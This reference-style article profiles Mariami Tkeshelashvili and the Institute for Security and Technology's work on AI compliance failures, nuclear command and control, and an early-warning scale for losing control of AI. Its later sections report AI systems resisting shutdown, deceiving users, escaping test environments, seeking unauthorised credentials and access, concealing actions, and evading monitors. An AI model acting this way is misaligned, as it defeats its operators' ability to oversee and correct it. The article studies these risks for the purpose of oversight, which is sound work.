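# Mariami Tkeshelashvili and the Institute for Security and Technology on AI risk and nuclear command and control

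## Who is Mariami Tkeshelashvili, and what has she written?

Mariami Tkeshelashvili is Director for Artificial Intelligence Security Policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit US think tank that studies the security risks of new technologies. She leads its AI Risk Reduction Initiative, which brings AI companies, researchers and policy experts together to work out what could go wrong with the most advanced AI models and what to do about it. Her reports there cover compliance failure and loss of control. Compliance failure occurs when an organisation causes harm by failing to meet laws, standards or its own rules. Loss of control occurs when an AI system departs from its authorised constraints and its operators can no longer prevent or limit the results.

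IST runs a separate programme on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Some of her colleagues and outside experts wrote IST's main reports on AI in NC3.

### Career

Tkeshelashvili came to AI from foreign policy. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) profile *Mariami Tkeshelashvili*, she has more than a decade of experience in international security and global governance. Early in her career, she helped governments across Eurasia strengthen their institutions, working on security and economic policy, crisis management, election integrity and media literacy. She then worked on transatlantic technology policy at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington. Her last post before IST was a fellowship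 with the Emerging Technologies Initiative at Johns Hopkins University, analysing what AI, quantum computing and biotechnology mean for national security. She also helped manage the Trilateral Technology Leaders Program, which the White House had launched.

Tkeshelashvili has a master's degree from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). She researched Russia, NATO and great-power competition in Germany and Czechia on two EU-funded scholarships. This research is about as close as her profile comes to nuclear questions, and the profile lists no nuclear post. It lists her areas of expertise as national security, AI security, the geopolitics of AI, strategic foresight and AI partnerships.

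She was a Senior Associate at IST when the institute interviewed her for *Q&A: Navigating AI Compliance* (2024). She had become Deputy Director by February 2026 and Director by July 2026.

### The AI Risk Reduction Initiative

The initiative studies foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build chatbots and other products. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funds it. The work was about two years old when the foundation renewed its grant in March 2025, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement (2025). In March 2026, the page for IST's *AI Risk Reduction Initiative* listed four people: Tkeshelashvili; Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive; Steven Kelly, its Chief Trust Officer, who had served in the FBI and on the National Security Council staff; and Ritika Verma, a cybersecurity analyst.

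Much of the reports' content comes from outside that team. A working group of AI companies, safety and security researchers, academics and policy experts meets privately, and the staff turn its discussions into reports. Partners abroad also take part. *Putting Research into Policy Action* (December 2025), for example, describes IST's joint work with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. A report with her name on it therefore often records what a group of experts could agree on, and it can be hard to tell which judgements are her own.

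### Her signed work

Her first large publication at IST came in two parts, both written with Tiffany Saade. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* (December 2024) draws lessons for AI from eleven past failures in other industries, including nuclear power. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (March 2025) presents 39 measures that AI builders and users could take to avoid repeating those failures.

The next month she turned to loss of control, first through a simulation. On 8 April 2025 she and Jennifer Tang, another IST researcher, ran a crisis exercise alongside a SAIS symposium in Washington, which they described in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Participants played US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs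 of foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure, and a hint that China might have reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The teams had limited time to decide how far to trust the intelligence, how to contain the incident and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that no plan or manual existed for any of these contingencies.

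The organisers concluded that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. One afternoon of role-play cannot establish that, but it can show where experienced people get stuck. IST used the results to shape its next round of research. The published account describes no nuclear element in the scenario.

That research led to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which IST released on 19 February 2026. The report adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to spot a coming attack, so that governments and companies can watch for signs that AI systems are escaping control. On the same day, Tkeshelashvili made the case for such monitoring to a general audience in *Something Mysterious Is Happening* (2026). It is the only piece in this group that she signed alone, so it is the best guide to her own voice.

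Two months later, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) applied the idea to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected defenders because it could find and exploit serious software flaws. Verma and Tkeshelashvili urged policymakers to think about loss of control rather than what criminals might do with such a tool, which was the focus of most commentary. The post, dated 29 April, was Tkeshelashvili's latest in IST's archive of AI publications at the end of that month.

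### Who wrote IST's nuclear reports

IST's nuclear work predates the AI Risk Reduction Initiative and has its own staff and funding. According to the project page for *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, IST began a joint study of AI and international security in 2018 with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2019 it hosted a discussion on the modernisation of NC3 systems around the world. The current programme dates from November 2024, when IST announced support from Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making adviser. A workshop in Washington the following spring drew more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society, and in December 2025 the programme entered a second phase with four working groups.

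Three reports carry most of this work:

- Alexa Wehsener, Andrew Reddie, Leah Walker and Philip Reiner wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), on the dangers of adding AI to nuclear command systems and on ways for states to reduce them. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored it.
- Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explained the parts of an NC3 system to the participants in the Washington workshop.
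- Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, set out for the same workshop which kinds of AI count as new in this setting. Sylvia Mishra is IST's Director of Nuclear Policy.

Tkeshelashvili is not an author of any of the three reports. She was also not on IST's April 2026 list of AI and NC3 experts, which named Reiner, Mishra, Brandon Cortino, Catherine Murphy and Rebecca Hersman. But the list also left out Alice Saltini, the first author of the July 2025 primer, so Tkeshelashvili's absence is only limited evidence that she hasn't worked on the subject. She may have written about it elsewhere.

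There is little reason to attribute the nuclear reports' conclusions to Tkeshelashvili just because IST also publishes her work. IST states in the loss of control report that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and that even the institute does not necessarily endorse their conclusions. The overlap between the two teams is Reiner, who leads IST, sits on both and is named on all three nuclear reports.

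### What NC3 does

The easiest way to understand NC3 is to follow one warning through it. This example uses the United States, whose system is comparatively well documented, and begins just after a long-range missile has left its silo on another continent.

A satellite with infrared sensors detects the heat of the rocket motor within about a minute. Several minutes later, ground radars detect the missile itself once it has risen above the horizon. The military wants both signals because they rely on different physics, so a single fault is unlikely to produce false readings in both at once. Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, compare the readings, estimate where the missile is heading and report how confident they are that the attack is real. This detection and assessment is called strategic warning.

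If the threat looks credible, the military connects the president with the secretary of defense and senior commanders. They need to know how many missiles are on the way, when and where the missiles will land, which US forces would survive and what responses are available. Decision support means supplying that information and those options. A missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. After the military detects the launch, assesses the threat and sets up the call, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

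Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The president usually chooses from strike plans that the military has prepared in advance. These plans go out of date when, for example, a mobile launcher moves or some of the forces assigned to a target no longer exist. Adaptive targeting is the function that revises them. Once the president has chosen, a code confirms his or her identity, and a command centre sends a short coded message to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos. The crews check the message against their own codes before they act. All of these links have to keep working during an attack that may be aimed at them, so the United States maintains backup command posts, some of them aboard aircraft.

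The first step can fail badly. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar sites and found that no sensor had detected a missile. Nothing on the screens revealed the error, and the officers caught it because they had an independent source and a few minutes to consult it.

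This also limits what a promise to keep a human at the point of launch can achieve. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes that non-binding understanding but describes a harder problem earlier in the process. AI that sorts sensor data or summarises intelligence could give leaders false confidence in their picture of events. The president would still make the decision, but based on information that nobody in the room could check in time.

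### Strategic stability and escalation

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for advantage. It depends heavily on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate.

A made-up case shows why. Two rivals each keep a hundred missiles in fixed silos, and either could destroy ninety of the other's in a surprise attack. In a crisis, each has reason to fear losing almost all its missiles if it waits, and each knows the other has the same fear. Both are therefore under pressure to fire first, even if neither wants a war. If each side moves half its missiles onto submarines the other cannot find, a first strike no longer prevents retaliation, and most of that pressure disappears. It would return if one side learned to track the other's submarines.

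Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A government may escalate on purpose, to make an opponent back down. It may also escalate by accident, or because it misreads an exercise or a defensive move as preparation for an attack. Short decision times make unintended escalation more likely because governments have less time to notice a mistake.

Much of the concern about AI in this field involves these two ideas, and it extends beyond nuclear systems. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that AI in conventional forces can also push a crisis towards nuclear use. It can shorten the time for decisions. An AI decision-support system whose reasoning nobody can inspect can make a commander more likely to act, a danger that grows with automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Autonomous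 weapons able to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces could also put its second strike in doubt, as the submarine trackers do in the made-up case. SIPRI leaves open whether such uses create new risks or mainly worsen old ones. Either way, a state that keeps AI out of its NC3 entirely could still face all of these risks.

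## What did she and Tiffany Saade learn from past compliance failures?

Tkeshelashvili and Saade concluded that one of the most prominent dangers for AI companies is putting speed and market share ahead of safety. They based this largely on well-known disasters in other industries, because AI was too new to have much of a track record.

### How they chose the eleven cases

The cases in *Part 1* run from 1979 to 2024:

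- **Nuclear power:** the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.
- **Aerospace:** the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.
- **Finance:** the collapses of the bank Lehman Brothers and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.
- **Data and biotechnology:** Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, the Theranos blood-testing fraud and the data breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe.
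- **Other:** the implosion of the Titan submersible and the CrowdStrike computer outage.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade chose the cases for their fame and consequences. Tkeshelashvili told the Institute for Security and Technology that cases such as Three Mile Island and Lehman were well documented and familiar to a broad audience. Newer ones, such as CrowdStrike, helped the two draw parallels with current technology. They also interviewed more than 20 people, including engineers, lawyers and compliance officers, and searched databases of AI incidents, lawsuits and fines.

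Tkeshelashvili and Saade define compliance failure as a failure to follow laws, standards, government guidance, international norms or a company's own policies, even confidential ones. Under this definition, a company that quietly breaks its own safety promise has failed to comply, even if no court could fine it.

### Three types of failure

An institutional failure starts when executives do not build a culture of compliance or the policies and oversight to support it. Lehman is an example. At times it held more than 30 dollars of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of little more than 3 per cent in their value could have wiped out that capital. It kept investing in risky mortgages as the market worsened, and used an accounting manoeuvre to move bad assets off its books temporarily. Tkeshelashvili sees a parallel in AI companies that feel pressure to cut corners and get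 to market first.

In a procedural failure, an organisation's working procedures and staff training do not match its policies. Tkeshelashvili and Saade give Three Mile Island as one example.

A performance failure occurs when an employee does not follow an established process or an automated system does not work as intended. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. US airlines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days. The company was confident in its checks because earlier updates had gone smoothly, but the checks missed this fault.

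Tkeshelashvili and Saade acknowledge that the types overlap. An investigator could blame the CrowdStrike outage on a bad file, on the inadequate testing that let it through, or on the managers who accepted that testing. The choice matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy.

### Three Mile Island, from cause to harm

The Three Mile Island accident happened at a civilian power station in Pennsylvania and involved no nuclear weapons. *Part 1* mentions weapons only briefly, when it refers readers to earlier research on accidents and warning systems.

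At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped as steam while the control room instruments showed that the valve was closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

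The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later explained the error. The indicator light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

The operators also had no gauge showing how much water covered the reactor core. They relied on the water level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, and that level was high. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The core overheated and partly melted. The President's Commission found that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if they had left the water running.

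The accident did little physical harm outside the plant. About two million people nearby received an average extra dose of around 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects. But the accident increased public fear of nuclear power, and the reactor never ran again. The President's Commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant, and more if not.

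Tkeshelashvili and Saade list the accident as both a procedural and a performance failure. The evidence supports both labels. The valve malfunctioned and the operators made mistakes, though some of those mistakes followed from their training.

There is a good case for calling the Three Mile Island accident an institutional failure too. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Operators there also cut the emergency water, but the plant escaped serious damage because the reactor was running at 9 per cent power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well expose the core. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. *Three Mile Island*, a GAO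 review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade draw no separate lesson for AI from Three Mile Island. Their general lessons include the need for independent checks on AI systems and openness about what those systems can and cannot do. Their examples for independent checks are Boeing, whose regulator let the company do too much of its own certification, and the Titan's operator, which skipped the usual third-party safety review. Three Mile Island also suggests that human oversight depends on accurate information. People were in charge of the reactor throughout, but their instruments gave them false information about what they most needed to know.

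### The 39 measures

*Part 2* contains 39 measures, of which 22 are technical and 17 concern policy. Tkeshelashvili and Saade arrange them by the stage of an AI system's life at which they apply. They assign 19 to builders, the organisations that develop models, and 20 to builders and users together. "Users" includes any organisation that deploys AI, such as a hospital or a bank.

| Stage | Measures | Who acts | Example |
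|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 4 | Builders | Test training data for bias |
| Model architecture | 6 | Builders | Form a compliance team from several departments |
| Training and evaluation | 9 | Builders | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses |
| Deployment | 5 | Builders and users | Train staff for their particular roles |
| Application | 3 | Builders and users | Limit how many queries a user can send |
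| User interaction | 5 | Builders and users | Let people opt out of automated decisions |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 7 | Builders and users | Arrange independent reviews |

Some of the measures mainly involve keeping records. For example, a builder would publish a "data card" for each model, listing where its training data came from, how the developers prepared the data and how they protected privacy. Someone who later finds a fault in the model could start by checking the card.

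Incident reporting is the measure closest to what was missing after Davis-Besse. An organisation would document and track each breach or malfunction and have set steps for escalating it. A separate measure is to share safety information with governments, other companies and civil society. Both would be needed, because the manufacturer and the NRC knew about Davis-Besse but the other plants did not.

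Another measure is for the organisation to decide in advance when it must switch an AI system off immediately, how staff would do so and how they would verify that it had worked. Verification is easy to overlook. At Three Mile Island, the operators had evidence that the system had sent a command to close a valve, and they took it as evidence that the valve had closed.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade also link some groups of measures to the types of failure. Data management and privacy practices address procedural failures. Better explanations of a model's behaviour and work to reduce bias address performance failures. Cybersecurity, safety benchmarks and incident reporting can help with both. They don't mention institutional failure in any of the nine recommendations they highlight in their summary, although a compliance team with members from the legal, engineering and audit departments could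 help prevent it.

Such a team can do little if executives ignore it. Any voluntary list of measures has this weakness, because the companies most likely to suffer an institutional failure are also the least likely to adopt the measures. Tkeshelashvili and Saade respond by appealing to self-interest, arguing that good compliance helps companies avoid fines, win government contracts, recruit staff and attract investors. They cite the consultancy Bain's finding that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work. The finding doesn't show that compliance raises profits, because well-managed companies may be better at both compliance and making money.

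### How far the comparison holds

All eleven cases ended badly, so they cannot show how often companies with the same habits do well. Suppose a hundred companies rush their products to market and five collapse. A study of those five would find haste every time, even though the other 95 survived. To learn whether haste raises the risk, a researcher would also need to know how many careful companies collapsed. The AI databases in *Part 1* have the same problem, because they record incidents, lawsuits and fines.

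Tkeshelashvili and Saade had no estimate for AI failures comparable to the one for nuclear reactor accidents. A 1974 study had estimated how likely different reactor accidents were, and found small leaks much more likely than the large ones on which the NRC concentrated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island combined that finding with the more than 400 reactor-years that US plants had operated, and concluded that an accident of this kind should have been expected in that time.

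They do not address the sampling problem directly. In *Part 1* they say they are cautious about explicit predictions, and in *Part 2* they write that history does not wholly dictate AI's future and that no set of measures can remove all risk. Their cases still show how a failure can unfold, which is reason enough to adopt a cheap precaution such as keeping logs. The cases are much weaker guidance for a company that can afford only ten of the 39 measures, because they do not show which ten would prevent the most harm. In *Part 2* they advise choosing measures in proportion to the system's intended use and risks.

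Tkeshelashvili and Saade accept that AI developers also differ from the industries in the cases. Regulated industries usually have a known regulator and clear definitions of safety, while US AI companies had neither when the two were writing. Nobody fully understands how the most advanced models reach their outputs, which makes rules for them hard to design. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also make it harder to decide who is liable for harm.

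Enforcement may be the most important difference. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for equipment and training, and expanded its inspection programme so that at least two inspectors lived near each plant and worked only there. The commission could compel plants to comply, while most of the 39 measures depend on companies' willingness to adopt them.

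AI companies were still subject to the law, however. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, settled a US government lawsuit alleging that its software had automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women aged 55 or over or men aged 60 or over. In a separate case against the software company Workday, a judge saw no basis in anti-discrimination law for treating decisions by software differently from decisions by people. These cases are closer to AI's problems than a reactor accident is, but they concern discrimination, where the law was already well developed, so they are a weaker guide to dangers for which legislators have yet to write rules.

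Even full compliance may not prevent accidents if the rules are poor. The NRC had licensed Three Mile Island without requiring a gauge for the water level over the core. Tkeshelashvili and Saade partly allow for this by including regulators, along with builders and users, among the groups whose mistakes can cause a compliance failure. For a technology as new as AI, bad or missing rules could be as serious a problem as noncompliance.

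### Laws and policies that have changed

Several of the rules in *Part 1* soon changed. Tkeshelashvili and Saade drew on guidance issued under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the publication of *Part 2*, which still cites it in support of a privacy measure. In August 2025 Colorado postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination from February to June 2026. That October, California moved the start of its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026.

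Most of the 39 measures remain useful despite these changes, since a company can keep logs or train its staff whatever the law requires. The changes affect the definition of compliance failure more, because once a government withdraws a rule, a company that ignores it no longer fails to comply, even though its AI is no safer.

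## How does she propose to detect a loss of control over AI?

Tkeshelashvili proposes borrowing a method from military intelligence. Analysts would list in advance the kinds of AI behaviour that might lead to a loss of control, look for evidence of them in real systems, and raise a warning level as the evidence mounts. She set out this proposal in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written with Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly. They drew on four closed meetings of the institute's working group between April and October 2025, interviews with AI researchers and engineers, and two crisis exercises. The paper covers large language models, which underlie chatbots, and the agents that companies build on them, but not artificial general intelligence.

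### What they mean by loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which operators can neither limit the results nor return the system to an earlier safe state. A system can therefore disobey instructions without its operators losing control. If an AI agent deletes the wrong files, and an engineer stops it and restores them from a backup, the company has had an accident but has kept control. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025, seems to use a broader definition. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, loss of control could include a system acting contrary to instructions or beyond its intended scope.

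They also distinguish losing control *to* AI, where people hand over more and more decisions until they can't take them back, from losing control *of* AI, where a system gets round its safety measures and gains abilities or connections that nobody authorised. Tkeshelashvili told the Institute for Security and Technology that human oversight had already begun to erode, and that the most dangerous case would be one so gradual that nobody noticed. Yet all seven warning signs in the report are things an AI system does, and none measures how much people have delegated, so the method could miss the gradual loss of control that worries her most.

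The report was prompted by a gap in understanding. Working group members said that laboratories and researchers were debating the details of loss of control while policymakers often did not know what the term meant, and IST saw signs of the same gap in its exercises. Loss of control is also harder to explain than malicious use, because nobody has yet seen a full case of it. The group therefore asked whether there had been any warning shots, how to recognise them and how to describe them to others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not estimate the chance of the worst case, but they argue that even a 5 per cent chance should make loss of control a national security priority.

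### From feared outcome to warning

US intelligence analysts developed a method called indications and warning after the Second World War to anticipate attacks. A country preparing for war has to move troops and build up equipment, so analysts listed such preparations and watched for them. An *indicator* is a development to look out for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening.

One of the report's indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition, which covers an AI system's attempts to obtain access, permissions, data or human help beyond what its operators allow.

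Analysts start from the feared outcome, a system that its operators can neither stop nor restore, and ask how it could come about. More money, computing power or access would help a system reach almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them without being told to. If it acquired its own accounts and a copy of itself on someone else's server, its operators would struggle to shut it down.

The observable signs come next, and for this indicator they include unusual requests for permissions, unexpected network connections and attempts to move data out. The table gives all seven indicators, with an example of each where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues provide one.

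| Indicator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to comply | Models acted covertly less often when they recognised a test |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting susceptible people | Models learned to target the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | A coding assistant invented data to hide its mistake |
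| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or help beyond what operators allow | No case carries this label |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal | A game-playing agent trained to collect coins learned to run to the right |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual weakening of safe behaviour | Researchers reported changes in ChatGPT's behaviour over time |

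The empty row is surprising because the report's summary presents all seven indicators as having already appeared. In one of the report's eleven groups of evidence, models copied themselves to other servers during an experiment. That would seem to fit the empty row, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues class it as scheming and self-preservation. In her own post that day, she wrote more cautiously that some of the seven had appeared.

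Clearer evidence soon followed. In April 2026 Verma and Tkeshelashvili applied the label to Mythos Preview, which had searched for credentials and tried to reach resources that Anthropic had deliberately made unavailable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) then applied it to several incidents that became public that summer. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that OpenAI models had left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. The models took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests. In one, the model tried and failed to obtain money for something it needed to finish the exercise. It had noted in its reasoning that its actions would be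 a real attack on the real internet, but it continued after concluding that the setting was staged.

### When to raise the alarm

Single indications tell a policymaker little, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add them up on a scale:

- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any signs.
- **Level 1:** signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in systems in use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
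- **Level 3:** incidents form a consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more indicators appear together.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is evidence of deliberate concealment and measurable harm.
- **Level 5:** controls no longer work and harm is occurring on a large scale.

Verma told the Institute for Security and Technology that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The criteria do not closely match this distinction. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover this up, and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in this case, along with concealment and harm, yet describe it as quickly contained. It belongs at Level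 4 if any one of the criteria is enough, but not if incidents must also be widespread. They don't make clear which they intend.

The same difficulty affects the only rating of real events. In August the Institute for Security and Technology put the summer's incidents at Level 2, because the behaviour had reached real systems and converged on unauthorised resource acquisition. There is a good case for Level 3, because similar behaviour had appeared in models from two companies and one incident combined three indicators. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in this incident an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. IST may have chosen the lower level because all the incidents began in tests, but it gives no reason for ruling out Level 3. If careful readers can place the same events at different levels, a government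 will struggle to use the scale to trigger action.

Developers and deployers are best placed to watch for a loss of control, since they hold the logs in which most signs of unauthorised resource acquisition would appear. IST also plans to keep monitoring, but it depends largely on what companies disclose. The warnings are meant mainly for policymakers, who could use them to decide when to pause, ask questions and intervene. The report does not specify which body would set the warning level or how to respond at each level.

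### What the report asks people to do

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make several requests, though they do not list recommendations for named bodies. They want developers and deployers to monitor AI systems continuously after release, because a one-off test can miss behaviour that changes later or appears only outside the test. They also want industry and policymakers to agree on their responses before the warning level rises. They promise further monitoring and later papers on how to reduce the risk.

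They also point out that countries with few auditors and weak regulators would be slow to notice a failure. They give the example of an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid, which might learn to maximise delivery speed and so neglect the people who are hardest to reach. They see early-warning signs as especially useful in such countries, but do not say who would do the monitoring or pay for it.

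### Why monitor behaviour that nobody can explain?

Researchers cannot fully explain why AI models behave as they do. In *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, Tkeshelashvili treats this as a reason to watch the models closely now. She compares AI to a child prodigy who keeps surprising the family. Some surprises are wonderful, but the family doesn't know what the child might do next.

She was responding to two essays circulating on LinkedIn, one presenting AI as a turning point for civilisation and the other urging readers not to panic. She thought both almost entirely ignored the evidence that existing systems already behave in worrying ways. She argues that people who use foresight to plan for AI's benefits in medicine and science should also apply it to the risks. She accepts that mystery drives discovery, but objects to being "incurious about risks that are already becoming visible".

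The history of medicine gives this some support, since doctors took fevers seriously long before they understood infection. But they had seen many patients and knew something about which fevers ended badly. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control, so the seven indicators are informed guesses about what would precede an event that has not happened. Her argument is therefore strongest as a case for keeping good records and reviewing them. It is less useful for deciding whether one strange incident justifies shutting down an expensive system.

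### Mythos Preview as evidence

Verma and Tkeshelashvili ask what a very capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some freedom to act and constraints that do not always hold. This danger calls for a different policy from misuse by criminals. Anthropic's limits on who can use Mythos Preview may reduce misuse, but they do not help much if the model exceeds its instructions while a trusted defender is using it. The two dangers can also combine, since an unauthorised user might accidentally cause a loss of control.

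Much of their evidence comes from Anthropic's system card, a document describing a model's tests and behaviour. Earlier versions of the model left a restricted environment and publicised it, and shut down more computing jobs than a user had asked. Some tried to cover up what they had done. In about 29 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which makes good test results less reassuring.

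In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research tasks on its own. But when testers gave it work in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and usually disguised what it was doing. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. It judged the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions to be very low, though higher than for previous models.

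Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reject the comparison because clients choose to climb. They think the public is more like passengers on an aircraft whose engine is AI. This is a fair objection about who bears the risk, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's main point, which they also accept, that greater ability can outweigh greater caution.

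Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before letting the model work as an agent more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili therefore want control to depend less on tests before release and more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it live, handling incidents and repeatedly deciding whether to let it continue. These proposals are more specific than any of the recommendations for developers in the February report.

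### What if the system hides the signs?

The main objection to the method is that a system able to conceal its behaviour might show no sign until it was too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede much of this. They write that AI could escape control in ways nobody has foreseen, that by Level 4 the system may already be in use on a large scale, and that it may act too fast for people to contain it. Some of their evidence strengthens the objection, including one set of experiments in which safety training sometimes taught models to recognise tests and hide their unsafe behaviour better. Because the scale is based only on signs that people observe, the warning level could fall as a system became better at hiding them.

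They have a partial answer. They expect loss of control to develop gradually, which would give people a chance to catch clumsy attempts before skilful ones. They also treat concealment as a sign of lost control. A monitor can look for gaps in a model's written reasoning, or for differences between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. They cite a 2025 study by Scott Emmons and colleagues, which found that models struggle to evade monitoring when they need to write out their reasoning to complete a task. But that may not hold for more capable models, or for models that do more of their reasoning where monitors can't see it.

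Resource acquisition is useful to monitor because it leaves traces outside the system. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own infrastructure with substantial help from AI-based defences. But such traces help only if somebody looks at them. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company didn't identify it until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure. Inattention can therefore delay a warning by months even when no skilled deception is involved.

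The method is more likely to catch a careless system than a careful one, so a low warning level is not enough on its own to show that a system is safe.

### A comparison with OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October and described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The comparison below is this reference's own, not Tkeshelashvili's or IST's.

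The incident would probably rate low on IST's scale. The model was still in research, so Level 1 would fit if it did not affect any outside system. OpenAI nevertheless responded to this one event by halting its most advanced work for eleven days, whereas IST's scale is mostly meant for detecting patterns and does not specify a response. Both approaches are useful, because a developer can investigate a single fault in its own system, while a government monitoring a whole industry needs some way to add up many incidents.

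OpenAI's new controls also address how to stop a fast system, a problem IST's method leaves unsolved. A central mechanism can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The models in the Hugging Face incident averaged about one action every 22 seconds, so at that pace only one or two more actions would get through. Somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order, and the activity in that incident lasted four and a half days.

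OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. This is close to the repeated authorisation that Verma and Tkeshelashvili had called for in April. But OpenAI itself detected the problem, chose the response and decided when to resume, whereas IST wants policymakers to have a basis for judging for themselves.

### What practitioners expect

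Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed a non-representative group of 111 US national security practitioners and experts. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15 to 75 per cent. Respondents split evenly, at 39 per cent each, on whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level abilities, and in written answers they pointed to the lack of any mechanism for acting on such a sign.

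The survey closed on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

### Do the report and posts mention nuclear systems?

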